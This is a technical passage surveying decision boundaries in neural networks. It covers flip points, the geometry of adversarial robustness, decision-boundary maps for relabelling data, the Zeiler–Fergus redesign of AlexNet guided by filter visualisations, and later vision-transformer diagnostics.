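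In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, the errors were much larger. The estimate was too low by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some others. Moving along the gradient until the network's answer changed gave far better estimates, which averaged 1.06 times the distance to the flip point. But for 7% of images, this path left the range of valid pictures before reaching the boundary.

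A common method of making adversarial examples also gave a misleading measure of robustness. It looks for the most damaging alteration within a fixed distance, here 0.5. For one image of a ship, it produced an altered image at a distance of 0.494, while the closest flip point was only 0.178 away. Judged by the first figure, the network would have seemed nearly three times as robust as it was.

### Distance and curvature in many directions

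One nearby boundary point could be an isolated weak spot. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many different directions lead to a nearby boundary. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest alteration that changed the network's answer, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. They also tested 100 random directions within the space that these 50 span, to see whether the boundary stays close in between.

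They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, so that the network learns to withstand them. The table gives each network's accuracy, in per cent, after a shift of a given size along the nearest direction and along the tenth.

| Size of shift | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, nearest | Adversarial, tenth |
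|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

A shift of 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a picture, would change each by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A shift of this size along the nearest direction cuts the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9%. Along the tenth direction, which is at right angles to the previous nine, accuracy falls to 10.5%. For this network, the changes remained hard to see even in the fiftieth direction.

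Distances also grew smoothly in the directions between these 50. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large, continuous areas around ordinary images, which contradicts earlier suggestions that they are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The evidence is less complete for the in-between directions than for the 50, because they counted a boundary point only if it was a valid image, and for the ordinary network this could exclude up to 60% of the random directions. The excluded points probably tend to be the distant ones, so the boundary may look closer than it is. But their search finds only an upper limit for each of the 50 distances, so the real distances could be shorter.

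To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues needed networks without ReLUs, because a ReLU boundary is flat within each region and bends only at the folds. They used ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and examined 50 images. The principal curvatures at a point on a surface describe how sharply the surface bends in different directions. They are all 0 for a flat surface and 1/r for a sphere of radius r. At every boundary point they measured, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more sharply in the directions of the adversarial examples than in random directions.

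Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. At a shift of 0.5, the ordinary network got everything wrong, while the adversarially trained one scored 65.4%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 4.4 points lower than the ordinary network's. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a larger design, the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

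Adversarial training also changed which classes lay on the other side of the boundary. A wider mix of wrong classes lay close to the images of all except two of the ten classes, birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between closeness in the input space and similarity of meaning. The effect is less certain because the mix widened for only six classes in the larger network.

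### Measuring the effect of training

Most studies of regions and boundaries describe what training did, using a finished network or a series of snapshots from training. Humayun and colleagues found that the boundary of a cat classifier changed little between the 50th and 100th passes through the data, shifted suddenly by the 150th, and barely changed after the 200th. They also compared networks trained with and without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Augmentation produced many more regions around test images in VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, but made less difference in VGG16 itself. They took the denser regions as a sign that a network will do better on new data.

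Later results complicate that reading. Balestriero and colleagues describe a digit classifier that was trained for about 37 times as long as it needed to fit its training data. By the end, the slice they examined had half as many regions, nearly all along the decision boundary and few around the training images. The network also became more robust to small changes in its input. Having many regions near the training data may therefore help a network fit the data but make its answers less stable.

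*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this late change. In many networks, a few activations grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a layer's input h to the surface where a unit switches is |w·h + b| / ‖w‖, where w and b are the unit's weights and bias. A huge entry in h makes this distance large for most units, so the input lies deep inside a region.

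Fahradyan and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. They counted how many units' switching surfaces passed close to each input and measured how often an attack failed to change the model's answers.

| Change to the model | Nearby surfaces | Answers that survive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.7 | 59.4% | 63.5% |
| four largest activations set to zero | 43.1 | 2.0% | 26.0% |
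| four random activations set to zero | 11.6 | 57.3% | 63.7% |

The large activations clearly have an effect that random ones don't. But removing them also cut the model's accuracy by more than half, so some of the lost stability may come from general damage to the model rather than from the geometry.

### Using the boundary to guide training

Adversarial training improves a network by finding inputs just across the decision boundary and training the network to classify them correctly, which pushes the boundary back. Engineers used this method long before Paiton and colleagues measured its effects, and it doesn't need a map of the boundary or a person to interpret one.

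Flip points offer a more deliberate way to change a particular behaviour. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) first uses them to explain a network that predicted credit-card defaults with 81.8% accuracy on test data. The network predicted that one customer with a current bill of $3,913 would default. If nothing but the bill changed, the prediction would reverse only when the bill fell to −$2,310,000, meaning that the bank owed the customer over two million dollars. The test accuracy did not reveal this fault.

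To test a repair, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary first created a fault by removing 70% of the younger customers from the training data. Age went from the least influential feature in the network's decisions to the third most influential. They then looked for customers labelled "default" whose closest flip point was older than they were, and customers labelled "no default" whose closest flip point was younger. They added these flip points to the training data with the customers' original labels and trained a new network. Age fell to 11th most influential, and accuracy rose from 80.83% to 80.9%.

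In this case, a boundary explanation was used to change a network in the intended direction. People chose to reduce the influence of age, and the flip points supplied the examples for doing it. The gain in accuracy is negligible, however, and the network trained on the full data had done better, at 81.8%. Yousefzadeh compares the repaired network only with the faulty one, so we can't tell whether other artificial customers with randomly changed ages would have worked as well.

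The 2019 paper on ships and planes also mentions a much larger gain, stating that accuracy could rise from 84% to nearly 95% by training on flip points "or by using more wavelet coefficients" (the numbers that summarise each picture). Using more coefficients gives the network more information about each picture. The paper does not report separate results for the two methods, so this is poor evidence that flip points improve accuracy.

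Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, use the theory of linear regions to guide training. When a unit's input is close to zero, the surface where it switches usually passes near the current example. They add a penalty to the loss that keeps these inputs small, which draws more surfaces towards the data and creates more regions there. The penalty is strongest early in training and then fades. On 500 random points in two dimensions, an exact count confirmed that the penalty produced more regions, and performance improved. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, accuracy was higher early in training and about the same or slightly better at the end. The method relies on a general principle about regions and doesn't require examining a trained network's boundary.

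This penalty pulls region edges towards the data, while the robust networks in the later studies had moved them away. The two aims may be compatible if edges near the data help early in training and hinder it later, which would fit a penalty that weakens as training proceeds. Balestriero and colleagues see the same conflict in batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's input during training and so concentrates the edges around the training examples. They suggest adding the number of nearby regions to the loss so that a network becomes stable sooner, but they present this as an open research question and give no results.

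## Maps of the decision boundary used to correct training labels

Engineers often want to see which examples in the whole dataset lie near the decision boundary and which have suspicious labels. A decision boundary map shows all the examples in one picture by laying the data out on a plane and colouring the space between the points by the classifier's predictions. The map is inexact, but an exact slice like SplineCam's passes through only a few of the training examples.

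### How to make a map

The map begins as a scatterplot. A projection P, commonly t-SNE or UMAP, gives each input a position on the plane and keeps similar inputs close together as far as possible. The scatterplot shows the classifier's predictions only at the data points, so filling the gaps requires an inverse projection P⁻¹, which turns a position on the plane into a complete input. A common choice is NNinv, a small neural network trained to reproduce the original data from the points' positions in the scatterplot.

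For handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the steps are:

1. Project the images, so that each one becomes a point with two coordinates.
2. Train NNinv to turn those two coordinates back into 784 pixel values.
3. Divide the plane into a grid, for example 256 × 256 cells.
4. For each cell p, compute the image P⁻¹(p), give it to the classifier f, and colour the cell by the answer f(P⁻¹(p)).

Each area of a single colour is one of the classifier's decision zones, and the boundary lies between neighbouring cells of different colours. Like TREPAN, the method needs only the classifier's outputs.

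### False islands and jagged borders

Reducing 784 numbers to two coordinates discards information, which the inverse projection can only estimate. A classifier with three inputs, x, y and z, can show how this distorts a map. Suppose it outputs "yes" when x + 2z > 1, so its boundary is a plane. The projection keeps x and y and drops z.

If the inverse projection fills in z = 0 everywhere, the map has a straight border at x = 1. If it fills in z = 0.2·sin(10y), the map of the same classifier has a wavy border at x = 1 − 0.4·sin(10y). Suppose instead that one data point at x = 0 has z = 0.6, and the inverse projection fills in 0.6 for the cells around it. There x + 2z = 1.2, so a small "yes" island appears inside the "no" zone. The map correctly shows the data point as a "yes", but the island's separation is an artefact of the map, because all the "yes" inputs form a single connected region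 in the input space.

An island on a real map can also reflect how the classifier actually behaves. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, list three possible causes: the projection has misplaced a point, the classifier has correctly separated similar inputs with different labels, or it has made a mistake. They mark the misclassified test examples on the map, which helps to identify the mistakes but requires true labels. They therefore also compare each point's nearest neighbours on the plane with its nearest neighbours in the data, delete the 15–20% of points for which the two sets match least, and build the map from the rest. The borders become smoother and many islands disappear, but the deleted points may include some that an engineer needs to see.

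The choice of method also matters. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado and Telea, 2023) compared three ways of making maps on four real datasets and found that none was best on every measure. Combining UMAP with NNinv sometimes produced islands that contained no data points, which makes them hard to check. This method failed altogether on news articles described by 5,000 numbers each.

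### Fifteen minutes of relabelling

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Benato, Grosu and colleagues (2024) observed that people had used these maps to explain classifiers but not to improve them. The only exception they knew of was a 2020 doctoral thesis that tested the idea with one user. Their own experiment deals with the common problem of a dataset with very few labels.

About 1% of the images started with true labels. An automatic method called DeepFA labelled the rest by spreading each known label to nearby points in a two-dimensional projection. It then retrained a network on these labels, projected the network's features again, and repeated the process five times. The resulting "pseudo-labels" were about 77% correct for handwritten digits.

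A person then looked at a map of a classifier trained on the pseudo-labels. Pointing at any cell brought up the image that the inverse projection produced there. The person could also fade the colours where the map was unreliable, using three measures:

- The projection error is ((1 − T) + (1 − C))/2. T (trustworthiness) falls when neighbours on the plane are not neighbours in the data, and C (continuity) falls when neighbours in the data end up apart on the plane.
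- The inverse projection error is the size of the jump in the input space between one cell and the next.
- The classifier's confidence is usually lowest near the boundary.

The person circled a group of points and gave them all a new label. The program retrained the classifier within about ten seconds, redrew the map and displayed the new accuracy. If accuracy had fallen, the person could undo the change.

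One of the two participants had helped build the program, and the other knew the second of the two datasets well. Each had at most five three-minute rounds per trial. The first dataset was 3,500 handwritten digits from MNIST, along with smaller subsets of them. A classifier trained on the pseudo-labels for all 3,500 scored 75.4%, and one trained on the true labels scored 89.5%. The table shows how many percentage points each person added to the 75.4% with each type of map.

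| Projection and inverse projection | Program builder | Other participant |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE with NNinv | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| UMAP with NNinv | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Autoencoder | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| SSNP (an autoencoder that also uses labels) | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| PCA with NNinv | 0.8 | −2.1 |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and restore data, so it supplies both projections. PCA is a simple linear projection. With t-SNE, the gain was 8.2 points, averaged across both people and all five dataset sizes.

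The second dataset, microscope images of six species of intestinal parasite, was harder. Benato and colleagues give its size as 2,696 images, but their counts for the six species add up to 3,852. The larger number seems to be right, because every classifier accuracy they report for this dataset corresponds to a whole number of images out of 1,156, which is 30% of 3,852. The classifier scored 85.6% with pseudo-labels and 87.9% with true labels, so there was little room for improvement. It scored 86.8% after the program builder corrected labels and 87.4% after the participant who knew the parasites did, which is 13 and 20 more test images classified correctly than with pseudo-labels.

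### What the gain can be credited to

No one in the experiment relabelled images without a map, so the gain may come from the new labels alone. A person who looks at badly labelled digits for 15 minutes will correct some of them even without the coloured background.

The differences between map types are some evidence against this. The same two people, with the same time limit, gained over ten points with t-SNE and almost nothing with PCA, so the display clearly mattered. But changing the projection also changes the scatterplot. t-SNE gathers similar digits into tight clusters, which a person can circle and relabel all at once, while PCA often leaves the classes overlapping. Benato and colleagues cite experiments by Bernard and colleagues in which having people choose points to label on a plain scatterplot could work better than having an algorithm choose them, provided the classes formed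 separate clusters. The clusters might therefore explain the whole difference, with no contribution from the boundary.

A better test would show one group the t-SNE scatterplot with the coloured background and another group the same scatterplot without it. A third group could see the map of an unrelated classifier as a control, like the random image regions in Shrestha and colleagues' experiment.

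The scoring is also a problem because Benato and colleagues calculated accuracy from the assigned labels "as if they were true labels". The figures therefore measure agreement between the classifier and labels that may be wrong. The program displayed training and test points together, and if participants relabelled test points to match the surrounding colour, the score would rise whether or not the new labels were correct. Participants could also undo a bad round, which favours lucky increases, but they did not always do so. In the parasite task, both participants' scores fell slightly after the first round.

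The classifier was also much simpler than most networks in use. It had no hidden layer, and Benato and colleagues chose it so that there would be enough errors to correct. In such a classifier, the boundary between any two classes is flat and each class occupies one connected region. Every separate island on its maps therefore misrepresented the classifier's regions.

False islands may do less damage here than in an explanation that people accept without checking. A person can look at the actual image before changing its label, so an error in the map may waste time without producing a wrong label. The risk is greater when someone relabels a whole group without checking each image. Benato and colleagues noticed that participants used the error displays mainly to avoid unreliable areas, but they did not measure how much the errors affected the results. They also point out that the program let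 people accidentally overwrite the few true labels.

### A surface through a much larger space

Even a map without islands or jagged borders leaves out nearly all of the input space. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, first demonstrated this using three measurements of each iris flower. Because the data had only three dimensions, they could plot the classifier's true boundary together with every point that the inverse projection had produced from the map's cells. These points formed a curved surface. The border on the map was the line where this surface crossed the true boundary, and the map showed nothing about inputs away from the surface.

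In one case, a decision tree's region for one class consisted of two separate blocks. Only one of the three mapping methods tested showed both. The other two each missed a block because their sheets did not pass through it.

Nobody can draw the sheet in more than three dimensions, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which points spread out locally. They took each point's 120 nearest neighbours and counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation among them. By this measure, MNIST digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 53, though other researchers' estimates range from 13 to 33. For the points behind the map's cells, the figure was almost exactly 2 with two of the methods and averaged 2.2 across the datasets with the third, DeepView. When they zoomed in on the areas where DeepView scored higher, the figure fell to about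 2. Artificial data with 10, 30 or 100 dimensions gave the same result.

We would expect this from a smooth function of two coordinates. Wang and Telea point out that it was not inevitable, because some extremely crinkled curves and surfaces fill a higher-dimensional space. But a map based on one would be unreadable, since neighbouring cells could stand for very different inputs.

Existing methods already have a milder version of this conflict. Wang and Telea's follow-up, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, finds that, among six inverse projections, the smoother ones stay further from the data, while those that reach more of the data produce crumpled sheets. A crumpled sheet crosses even a flat boundary many times. Logistic regression always has a flat boundary between two classes, yet two of the six methods showed it with a jagged border or disconnected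 zones. An engineer who saw only those maps might try to simplify a classifier whose boundary was already flat.

This limits what a person can learn about a suspicious label. In the three-input example, the data point (0.5, 0, 0.5) gets the answer "yes", because 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. On the map that fills in z = 0, it lies in the "no" zone, because the colour there shows the answer for (0.5, 0, 0). The mismatch therefore does not mean that the label is wrong. The program can avoid this confusion by also displaying the classifier's answer for the data point itself.

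### Letting the user move the surface

One response, used in *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026), is to let the user choose where the sheet goes. An encoder is trained to store what the projection loses in a code z of 16 numbers, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the input from z and the input's position on the plane. Another network is trained to predict the position from z, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail, so that z doesn't repeat information the position already provides. For handwritten digits projected with t-SNE, the position mostly determined which digit the decoder produced, and z determined the handwriting style.

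For a cell p where no data point lies, the program estimates a code z_p from the data points. The user then picks a source cell on the map and a real example as the target, and moves a slider that sets α. The inverse projection becomes

P⁻¹(p) = decoder(p, z_p + α·K(p)·Δz)

where Δz is the difference between the target's code and the source's. K(p) is 1 at the source and shrinks towards 0 further away, so only nearby cells change much. At α = 0 the sheet is in its usual place. Raising α pulls the part around the source towards the target, and a negative α pushes it the other way.

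Wang and colleagues combined the sheets from 50 slider settings, which raised the intrinsic dimension from about 2 to about 3. This gain in coverage is small for data with dozens of dimensions. Each map is still a sheet, and the user has to decide where to move it.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the adjustable decision map only on artificial data with three dimensions and six classes. They also ran a study in which 15 people edited pictures of animals, but nobody in it used a map to find or correct a classifier's mistakes. All 15 transferred a smile from one dog to another, but most attempts to transfer it to a cat failed. Many found the sliders confusing at first, and Wang and colleagues concede that users cannot easily tell what z controls.

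### Projecting attributions instead of pixels

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) keeps the fixed sheet but arranges the data differently. Two photographs of the digit 2 in different colours are far apart as lists of pixel values, even if the network recognises both from the same strokes. An ordinary projection may therefore scatter the 2s across the plane and break the map into fragments.

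Watkin and colleagues first calculate an attribution for every pixel, called its Shapley value. This is the change in the network's output when the pixel is added to a selection of the others, averaged over many selections. They then project these values instead of the images. The inverse projection still produces ordinary images, because the network takes images as input. The table compares the resulting maps with ordinary ones. Map accuracy is the percentage of images that land on a cell whose colour matches the network's prediction.

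| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Ordinary map | Shapley map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 95.3 | 25.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-4 (aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships) | 89.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |

The very large improvement on house numbers shows that the ordinary mapping itself caused most of the fragments on its map. On the other two datasets, the Shapley map was about five points worse. The calculation is also slow. It took 21 hours for the house numbers, although a subset of 10,000 images gave an equally accurate map in about three hours.

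The images generated for the cells are often poor. For CIFAR-4, neither map's inverse projection produced anything that resembled the original photographs. Watkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a map should show how the network behaves, and inputs far from the data help to show this. But an engineer can learn little about how the network classifies photographs of deer from how it classifies coloured blurs.

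Watkin and colleagues also used their map to improve a network's training. On the map, the digits 3 and 7 each occupied several separate zones, which corresponded to light digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on light ones. They applied an edge filter, which removes brightness and keeps outlines, to only the 3s and 7s. A network trained on the result was 1.3% more accurate. Earlier researchers, working from scatterplots, had filtered all ten digits and gained 0.65%.

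Choosing which images to filter requires knowing their labels, and Watkin and colleagues do not say how they treated the test images. If they filtered the 3s and 7s there too, any outline image had to be a 3 or a 7, so the filter revealed part of the label. If they left the test images unfiltered, the network had to recognise ordinary 3s and 7s after seeing only their outlines in training, which would be more likely to lower its accuracy than to raise it. Filtering two other digits in the same way would show whether the gain depended on choosing 3 and 7 from the map.

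## The filter images that led Zeiler and Fergus to redesign AlexNet

Engineers can also use pictures of a network to improve its architecture. The best-known case is Zeiler and Fergus's (2013) redesign of AlexNet, the convolutional network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus complained that nobody understood why such networks did so well, so designers had to rely on trial and error. They made pictures of what AlexNet's units responded to, changed the design to fix what they took to be faults, and got a lower error rate.

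### Filters and stride

A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional layer applies to one patch of the image after another. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels. Each filter produces one activation per position, and the grid of these activations is the filter's feature map. The stride, which is the number of pixels between one position and the next, is 4 in AlexNet's first layer.

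A large stride saves computation but can cause aliasing, in which a fine pattern is recorded as a coarse one. Suppose an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, and a filter's response rises and falls with them. With a stride of 4, the layer samples this response at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and the samples repeat only every 20 pixels. The next layer therefore receives a signal like the one from stripes four times as wide. With a stride of 2, the samples are close enough together to preserve the true period.

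### From one activation back to the pixels

We can view first-layer filters as small colour pictures because their weights apply to pixels. The weights in later layers apply to feature maps, so Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to trace activations back to the image. It reuses the trained network's weights and needs no further training.

1. Run a photograph through the network. At every max-pooling step, record which position held the largest activation.
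2. Choose one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position, with zeros around it.
4. Apply a ReLU to the result.
5. Apply the transposed filters. Each value pastes a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, onto the layer below, and overlapping copies add up.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels.

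In a one-layer example, the filter (−1, 2) moves with a stride of 1 along a row of five pixels, (0, 3, 1, 0, 2). The weighted sums are 6, −1, −1 and 4, and the ReLU turns them into 6, 0, 0 and 4. Pooling keeps the larger value in each pair, 6 and 4. To visualise the 6, we set the 4 to zero, return the 6 to its recorded position, the first, and paste the filter there, multiplied by 6. This gives (−6, 12, 0, 0, 0), a dark pixel beside a bright one. The pattern comes from the filter, and the photograph determines only its position and strength. In a deeper network, the recorded positions also determine the arrangement of many such copies, so the picture resembles a piece of the photograph.

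For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the nine strongest activations across 50,000 validation photographs, next to the image patches that produced them. In their redesigned network, the second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The nine patches for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but the visualisations highlighted the grass in their backgrounds.

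### The faults and the redesign

AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer contained artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus blamed on aliasing from the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced the first-layer filters to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new filters looked more distinct, and the artefacts disappeared. Pictures taken during training also showed a few first-layer filters dominating the rest, so Zeiler and Fergus capped the size of every filter's weights.

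The table gives error rates on the validation photographs, in per cent. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Redesigned network | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| Redesigned network with larger layers 3 to 5 | 37.5 | 16.0 |

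The redesigned network classified 800 more of the 50,000 photographs correctly by the top-5 measure. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Zeiler won the 2013 contest under the name Clarifai with an error of 11.7%, and the pair's joint entry had an error of 13.5%. Contest entries combine many design choices, so these error rates are weak evidence about the filters.

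### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation in the strongest fifth-layer feature map. They wanted to know whether the network recognised the object or its surroundings, and whether the deconvnet pictures showed what activated a feature map.

Covering the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian" and the activation in a feature map whose picture showed the face. When the face was covered but a nearby ball was visible, the network answered "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the network's answer depended most on a wheel. So even an accurate picture of a strong feature can mislead people about why the network gave its answer.

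The occlusion test doesn't use the deconvnet, so its results could have contradicted the deconvnet's pictures. But Zeiler and Fergus published only three examples of the test, all for the fifth layer, and they based the redesign on pictures of the first two layers.

### What lowered the error

The redesigned network differed from AlexNet in more than its first layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split AlexNet between two graphics processors and left out some connections in layers 3 to 5. Zeiler and Fergus restored those connections and also used a stride of 2 in the second layer. They report no run that changes only the filter size or only the stride of the first layer, so we can't tell how much either change contributed to the 1.6-point gain.

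*OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), which Fergus co-wrote, shows how much design choices other than filter size and stride could matter. Its fast model kept AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters and stride of 4, but had more feature maps in its later layers and simpler pooling. Its top-5 error was 17.1%, against 18.2% for AlexNet. That is about two-thirds of the gain from Zeiler and Fergus's redesign, although Sermanet and colleagues also tested their model in a slightly different way. They used a stride of 2 in their more accurate model, explaining that a larger stride is faster but less accurate.

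A smaller stride may also help by enlarging the feature maps, a benefit unrelated to aliasing. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, trained a close relative of AlexNet on images of different sizes. In one experiment they adjusted the first layer's filters and stride to keep the feature maps after the first pooling step the same size. They concluded that larger images help mostly by enlarging the maps in deeper layers, and much less by supplying finer detail. The 2013 redesign enlarged the maps after the first pooling step from 27 × 27 to 55 × 55, which could account for some of its gain. But the second layer's stride shrank them again, and layers 3 to 5 had 13 × 13 maps in both networks, so map size is at best a partial explanation.

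An ordinary search would probably have found the smaller filters and stride, but slowly. Each training run took Zeiler and Fergus 12 days on one graphics card, so trying four filter sizes with three strides would have taken 144 days. The filter images may have saved most of that time. This advantage is smaller now that training is faster. By 2016, Mishkin and colleagues could train a network on smaller images in a day, and they tested dozens of design choices one at a time without looking at filters. Together, the best changes that added little computation raised top-1 accuracy on full-size images by 4.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the 2013 redesign, though some of those ideas were newer than 2013. *Learning strides in convolutional neural networks* (2022) lets gradient descent adjust the strides during training, which gave consistently high accuracy even from poor starting values.

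### Pictures that mostly redraw the photograph

The deconvnet differs from an ordinary gradient in how it sends a signal back through a ReLU. The gradient passes the signal wherever the unit was on, while the deconvnet passes it wherever the signal is positive. The deconvnet did not always work well without max-pooling, so *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which passes the signal only where both conditions hold.

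| Unit's weighted sum | Signal arriving from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. For any patch of the photograph, about half of the random filters give a positive sum. Each of these filters partly matches the patch and is otherwise random, so averaging many of them cancels the random parts and leaves the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with positive coefficients, so it reproduces the photograph whichever class we start from. The gradient's coefficients have both signs, so it produces only noise.

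The deconvnet also produces noise in this network, because it includes the filters that were off. When max-pooling is added, the photograph reappears, because the recorded positions are mostly ones where the filter was on. In the experiments, both methods produced a recognisable cat from a version of VGG16 with random weights.

After training, the copy leaves out parts of the image. Patches without edges, for instance, tend to drop out in the first layer. In a trained VGG16, starting from a different class hardly changed the pictures from either method, so a clean picture is easy to mistake for an explanation of the network's choice. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but barely changed the pictures from the other two methods.

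These results show that a picture of this kind cannot be read as a map of what drove the answer when it starts from a class score. They matter less for the 2013 redesign, because Zeiler and Fergus started from single activations in the middle of the network, which Nie and colleagues did not test. They also don't affect the images of the first-layer filters, which show the weights directly. It is less clear that the missing middle frequencies in those filters were a fault. The network in *Striving for Simplicity* lacked the usual edge filters in its first layer but developed them in its third, so a later layer can sometimes supply what the first one lacks.

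The second-layer artefacts are more doubtful evidence, because the deconvnet itself can produce regular patterns. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces checkerboards in computer-generated images to transposed filters whose size is not a multiple of the stride, which makes the pasted copies overlap unevenly. With 11 × 11 filters and a stride of 4, some pixels can receive nine copies and others only four. With 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2, the range is 9 to 16, so the overlap is more even and the pattern is finer. The pictures might therefore have looked cleaner after the redesign even if aliasing had never harmed AlexNet's accuracy. This is an inference, because Odena and colleagues studied other networks. The stripe example also shows that a stride of 4 can lose information. Even if the pictures were unreliable, they could still suggest a worthwhile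 experiment, as a rule from a surrogate tree can.

### Design changes prompted by pictures since 2025

Researchers still study filters in this way. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on work that sorted millions of trained filters into a few recurring shapes and found that eight were nearly enough. Networks that used idealised, mathematically defined filters instead of learned ones performed almost as well, so this study led to a simpler design rather than a more accurate one.

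Most recent examples involve vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, or vector. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed bright specks in maps of these networks' activations. They found that the networks were using uninformative background patches to store information about the whole image. They added a few empty inputs, called registers, to hold this information instead, and the specks disappeared.

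In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues confirmed much of this but found that the diagnosis did not fit every model. Small networks could also have the oversized vectors, and in one network a bright speck on the attention map, which shows how strongly the network weights each patch, did not correspond to an oversized vector. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get a similar effect without the redesign, by editing the activations that create the large vectors in a finished network.

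The best-controlled example is *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters that learns from unlabelled images. As training went on, its features became better for classifying whole images but worse for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. To find out why, the researchers chose one image patch and coloured all the others by how similar their vectors were to its vector. After 200,000 training steps, the similar patches were mostly relevant, but by 600,000 steps many unrelated patches also appeared similar.

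The researchers then added a penalty to the loss:

L_Gram = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is a patch's vector in the current network, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains the corresponding vectors from an earlier version of the network. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The penalty therefore preserves the earlier pattern of similarities but lets the vectors themselves change.

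With the penalty, the segmentation score on a standard test rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier version worked from sharper images. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. Using a version from a million steps into training, whose similarities were already noisy, was harmful, so the gain depended on which similarities the penalty preserved. The 2013 study had no comparison of this kind. But falling test scores had revealed the problem before anyone drew the maps, and the maps only helped to locate it.

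The remedy may work differently in other networks. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a version of the penalty with a different reference network made a medium-sized transformer much better at matching the same point across two views of a scene. In a larger transformer, it did not consistently improve matching, but it made the image's appearance easier to recover from the deep layers.

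## Images optimised to excite a unit, and tests of what they show

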